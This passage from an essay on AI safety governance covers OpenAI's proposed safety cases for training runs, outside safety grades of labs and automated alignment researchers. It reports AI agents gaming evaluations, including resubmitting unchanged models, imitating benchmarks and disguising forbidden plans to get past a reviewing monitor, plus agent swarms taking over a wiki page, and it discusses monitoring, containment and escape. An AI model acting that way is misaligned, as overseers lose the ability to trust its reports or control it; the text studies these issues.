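On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company responsible for those agents, proposed making such evidence a condition of further training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

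The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines with three layers. Developers should clean the training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should record how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if this exceeds a set threshold. To contain the models, developers should do a safety analysis, then let versions from the current run attack the sandboxes, and close the gaps they find. A live monitor should alert someone on duty and pause a run before it does harm. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can edit them.

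OpenAI also proposes that several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each case, and that any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The research executives in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules would give a small safety team far more influence than Superalignment had, because the team's leader could stop a run without anyone else's support.

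By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. It could not yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depended heavily on containment and monitoring. A safety case for a training run can therefore be sound even if the model is misaligned, as long as the model cannot escape. That is a reasonable standard for a closed environment, but a lab could meet it many times without making progress on alignment. The September guidelines do not cover deployment, where containment offers less protection.

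A safe model can fail this test for lack of evidence, which might take its developers a long time to gather. If a model goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it recognises them as tests.

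A dangerous model can pass if the argument for its safety has a flaw that nobody notices. Zvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests do not provoke subversion, no model has attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The argument could fail at the third claim, which depends on the fourth. If the monitors miss most attempts, finding none is very weak evidence that none occurred.

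The value of a safety case also depends on who accepts it and what they count as safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody must decide what is acceptable. At OpenAI, the reviewers are its own executives. The embedded assessors add an outside view, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. It could eventually review safety cases, but its members would be the companies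 it judged.

Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed an industry-wide version. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level of ability. For the first level, the evidence would mainly concern whether people can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman want to base the levels partly on perplexity, but OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check. Pachocki accepts that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A lab's models could therefore become considerably more capable while officially remaining below a set level.

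Unlike the other tests, the requirement has consequences for a lab that fails it. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. If a lab always has to do this, a safety team that is too small delays the company's products, which gives managers a commercial reason to enlarge the team. They also have a commercial reason to accept a weak case, so the reviewers' independence matters even more than the team's size. Zvi was unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of its position in September.

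### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes a report card on AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on public policies, research and reporting. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five companies also completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

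The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine AI companies. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The category closest to alignment is "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this category, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The report credits the companies with constructive attempts but calls their efforts "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

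The overall grade hides much of this. Each letter stands for a number, with 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F. If the six categories count equally, a company with a B in five of them and an F in existential safety would average 2.5, not far below Anthropic's winning 2.66. That company would fail under Yudkowsky's rule that the weakest dimension decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a D for existential safety, the most important category, and 2.67 overall. By July, Anthropic's existential safety grade had risen slightly and its overall score had slipped to 2.66. Neither change is large enough to mean much, particularly since the institute had added two indicators.

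A company can improve its grade by publishing more, because reviewers cannot credit work they do not know about. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. A company with excellent policies might still train a dangerous system.

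Mistral, which came last, said that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. This objection has some force when a grade depends on policies that only a closed service could enforce, but less when the institute asks questions and gets no reply. A lab with modest models and a sensible internal process could fail by keeping quiet. Under Yudkowsky's standards, some of that silence would count in the lab's favour. A lab could follow both approaches by publishing its evidence about safety and keeping its methods for building stronger models secret, but a single paper often contains both the evidence and the methods.

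### Two invented labs

Suppose Lab A spends 35 percent of its research budget on safety. In six months it finds 20 new kinds of failure in its models and fixes 15, but it has no accepted safety case for its next training run. Lab B spends 5 percent, builds weaker models and has an accepted safety case for them.

| Test | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the research budget | Passes | Fails |
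| Six dimensions | Unknown, though it may have the resources | Fails on resources, because it has no lead |
| Task list | Behind, if a safety case is due at its level | On schedule, if its case covers its current models |
| Backlog | Fails, with 5 more failures than before | Unknown until it reports what it found and how hard it searched |
| Safety case before work continues | Fails | Passes |
| Outside grade | Probably the better of the two if it publishes its research | Probably the worse |

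The budget test and the safety case lead to opposite conclusions about both labs. Suppose Lab A has a research budget of 10 billion dollars a year and Lab B has 1 billion. Lab A then spends 3.5 billion on safety and Lab B spends 50 million, a seventieth as much. Suppose also that Lab A's next model needs 6 billion dollars' worth of safety work before an honest reviewer could accept a case for it, and that Lab B's models need 30 million. At those rates of spending, Lab B could do its work in just over seven months, while Lab A would need almost 21.

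Lab A would need 60 percent rather than 35 if it plans to start training in a year, but 35 percent is enough if it is willing to wait 21 months, assuming that no serial step in the work takes longer than that. Whether the budget is adequate therefore depends on when the lab decides to start training, which its accounts do not show.

Lab A's missing safety case is not in itself evidence of recklessness. If the lab postpones the run, it is behaving as a careful company should, and the requirement has worked. If it trains the model anyway, its spending seven times Lab B's share on safety protects nobody. The twenty new failures in its backlog may mean that its models are unusually bad or that its testers are unusually good, and a second, independent team could help to find out which.

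Lab B's 5 percent is proportionate to what it builds now, but would be far too small if it decided to build something as capable as Lab A's next model. Its current safety case covers only particular models in a particular use, so it would lapse. At 50 million dollars a year, Lab B would need 120 years to do 6 billion dollars' worth of work. It could shorten that greatly by copying Lab A's methods if Lab A had published them, but it would still have to check them on its own system.

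### What a percentage can establish

Input measures, such as the share of a lab's research budget spent on safety, are most useful for exposing neglect. If a lab's leaders say that AI might kill everyone within ten years, and the lab trains frontier models but spends only 1 percent of its research budget on safety, they have to explain why so little is enough. A good explanation might be strong evidence that an inexpensive method works. Without one, the lab is failing by its own estimate of the danger, and critics can say so without settling how hard alignment is. The share can also show whether a lab's priorities have changed from year to year and whether it has kept a promise, though outsiders were never able to check OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

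A high share is much weaker evidence. Labs tend to spend more on safety when they think their models are dangerous, just as a city with many fires will probably have a large fire brigade. Someone who compared cities without accounting for this might conclude that firefighters are useless or harmful. Someone who compared labs' safety budgets might make the opposite mistake and judge the highest spender most favourably, though it may also have the most dangerous models. The comparison is fair only between labs whose models pose similar risks.

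Nobody can tell from the share devoted to safety whether the researchers chose the right problems, how many failures they have missed, or whether a given model is safe to train further. Bowman imagines a sceptic who thinks the dangers are nonsense. Such a person could run a lab under the one-third rule for years by relabelling existing work, but would have much more trouble getting a safety case past reviewers who did not work for the lab and could stop the training run.

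The budget figure is still useful, because a safety case can show that one system is acceptable but not how long the next case will take. If Lab A published its safety spending next to its own estimate of the work remaining, anyone could divide the estimate by the spending to see how long the work would take, then compare that with the date the lab plans to start training.

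## Whether automated researchers can make up for small teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to have an automated researcher do most of the work of aligning stronger systems. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, but it and Anthropic are still pursuing the idea. If each alignment researcher could direct dozens of agents, a team of 100 could do the work of a thousand or more, and its headcount would matter much less.

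Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to try them, and that this shortage of human researchers is holding alignment back. Anthropic asks in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that already help to build their successors can give alignment researchers the same boost. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, and gives help with alignment as one reason in *Research acceleration* (2026). Pachocki hopes AI will also help with the hardest theory, because he doubts that people will soon find a satisfactory account of generalisation without more powerful systems.

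### Problems that come with a score

The best evidence for this hope comes from tasks that a computer can score. Wen and colleagues worked on the weak-to-strong problem and, like Burns and colleagues, measured success by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. On a task of predicting which chat answer people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, recovered 97 percent in five days for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

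A broader test followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models:

- sycophancy;
- giving in to jailbreaks;
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination;
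- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The program disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

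Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the training closed. For example, training that raised a model's honesty rate from 40 to 85 percent would close 75 percent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one.

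Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the group submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

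Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents saw their scores and tried again about 150 times for each fault. A human idea that helped on four benchmarks but not the fifth scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

Picking the best of 150 attempts also inflates the agents' result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the human ideas averaged 20 percent. But Anthropic says the agents' best method performed only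 20 percent better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though the chips for training are extra. A lab could afford to repeat such a search for every measurable fault in every new model, a recurring task that would overwhelm a small team.

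Anthropic has tried using an automated researcher on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which received the full training, closed 72 percent. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only ten faults, so the narrow difference does not mean that it had nearly replaced the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

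Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is more accurate, because the agents could only improve scores on tests that somebody had already designed. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from trying out ideas to designing good tests.

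### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's mid-August 2026 figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday comes from ordinary use rather than an experiment. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the researchers' working time, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months.

The figure counts the hours agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. OpenAI's research organisation would have 4.1 times the labour its staff supply if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, and 1.3 times if it were worth a tenth as much. OpenAI does not claim to know how the two compare, and warns that overall research will probably speed up less than these measures suggest.

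OpenAI looked at tasks that agents had completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, and found that over half had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a rescue, so this does not show how much time people saved. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

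OpenAI sorts the agents' work by stage, such as designing or analysing an experiment, but doesn't report how much of the work serves safety and how much serves capabilities.

### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

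The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The logs show that the agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on an approach after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents added caveats to their claims when they needed to redesign the study. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

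Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The result could also go out of date quickly. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents resolved all but one of these errors themselves.

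Opus 4.8 did well in Chen and colleagues' study and badly in this one. The studies differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that the agents in Chen and colleagues' study received a reliable score after every attempt. How far automated researchers can replace people therefore depends on how much alignment work can be scored that way.

### Who checks the work

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment lack a clear test of success. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. At every step, somebody has to turn a large body of research into an overall estimate of whether the next system is scheming, and nobody can check that estimate by releasing the system and waiting. People have to judge how well experiments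 on weaker models, honesty tests and measurements of a network's internal activity predict what a stronger system will do, and their judgement may be systematically wrong.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. As agents improve, some of their arguments may become too difficult for any person to follow.

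Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots. A lab could have 50 studies suggesting that its next system is safe, all of which assume that the system can't recognise a test. If that assumption is false, the studies could all be wrong, and having so many would only make the lab more confident. Agents honestly doing their best could still help persuade a lab to release a dangerous system.

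Anthropic's researchers have a partial answer. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. Their agents had to describe each method before knowing its result, so they could not invent a better-sounding explanation afterwards. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for work that has no score. But researchers can only confirm such a solution on tasks with known answers, and would have to trust that it generalises to other tasks.

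### Whether the researcher can be trusted

An agent might also deliberately deceive its supervisors. Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing system would approve it. Chen and colleagues excluded all these attempts, and none produced a method they reported.

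The true rate could be higher, since the monitors would have missed any cheating that the agents hid well. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Pachocki's evidence that this kind of monitoring is weakening at OpenAI makes the warning more serious.

The labs' plans rely on teams of AI agents, and Anthropic has found that such teams produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, took over a page of a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

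The labs respond with monitoring, containment and outside scrutiny. Zvi describes Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, which covers models in internal use as well as in training. Scrutiny should cover these stages because an automated researcher might do most of its work before the public has access to it.

Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, objects to the strategy as a whole. According to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*, a Romanian news report that draws on the BBC, she criticised the focus on internal AI agents instead of stricter regulation and safeguards. She argued that building such agents is not enough to address the problems already associated with AI models, including security risks, lost jobs, errors and fraud. Several of these problems lie outside alignment, since even a perfectly aligned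 model could replace an office worker.

Pachocki's essay answers part of her criticism. He calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce, and he does not offer the automated researcher as a substitute for regulation. But the agents are already working before any such standards exist.

### Who gets the extra labour

Even competent and trustworthy agents might not help safety research finish first, because they also speed up capabilities research. According to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development has raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers get quicker and clearer feedback, because they can train a model, run a benchmark and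 try again. Chen and colleagues accept that alignment may therefore improve more slowly. An attempt in their study took half an hour of training, but a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days would take much longer to measure. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

The earlier formula for the time a safety programme needs, *T* = *S* + *P*/*N*, can include AI labour:

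*T* = *S*/*a* + *P*/(*bN*)

Here *a* is the number of times faster that AI makes serial work, and *b* is the same for parallel work. Take the earlier invented programme, with 3 years of serial work, 600 researcher-years of parallel work, 100 researchers and a deadline of four years. Without AI it needs 9 years. Suppose AI makes parallel work ten times as fast and serial work one and a half times as fast. The programme then needs

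3/1.5 + 600/(10 × 100) = 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 years.

Headcount now matters much less, because most of the remaining time is serial work. Doubling the team to 200 would previously have saved three years, but now it would save less than four months.

The programme would easily meet a four-year deadline, but AI also brings the deadline closer. The safety work would finish more than seven months late if the dangerous model arrives in two years, and almost five months early if it arrives in three. The programme succeeds as long as AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of less than about 1.54. Speeding up safety research by the same factor as capabilities research would not be enough. If AI made both three times as fast, the safety work would take three years and the model would arrive in 16 months.

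Human checking could also make the programme miss a three-year deadline that it would otherwise meet. Suppose checking a piece of parallel work takes people a fifth as long as doing it themselves. Parallel work can then go at most five times as fast, however fast the agents are, and the programme needs 3.2 years.

A lab partly controls how much AI speeds up each kind of research, because it decides what its agents work on. Suppose the lab also has 1,000 capabilities researchers, who would need four years to build the model, and agents that can do the parallel work of 1,900 people. Serial safety work takes two years in every case.

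| Agents on safety | Agents on capabilities | Safety work finished | Dangerous model built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1,710 | 4.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 900 | 1,000 | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,300 | 600 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,567 | 333 | 2.4 years | 3 years |

The size of the human team and the supply of agents are the same in each row. Safety research finishes first only if the lab gives it at least about two-thirds of the agents. Even then, a rival that builds the same model in under two years would finish before the safety research does, so how other labs divide their agents matters too.

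When a safety rule frees labour and chips, labs will not necessarily move them to alignment. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how labs use the computing power that new controls free. Automated researchers can make up for a small safety team only if the lab reserves enough agents and chips for safety work. The Superalignment team, which also planned to rely on automated researchers, could not get the computing power it asked for.
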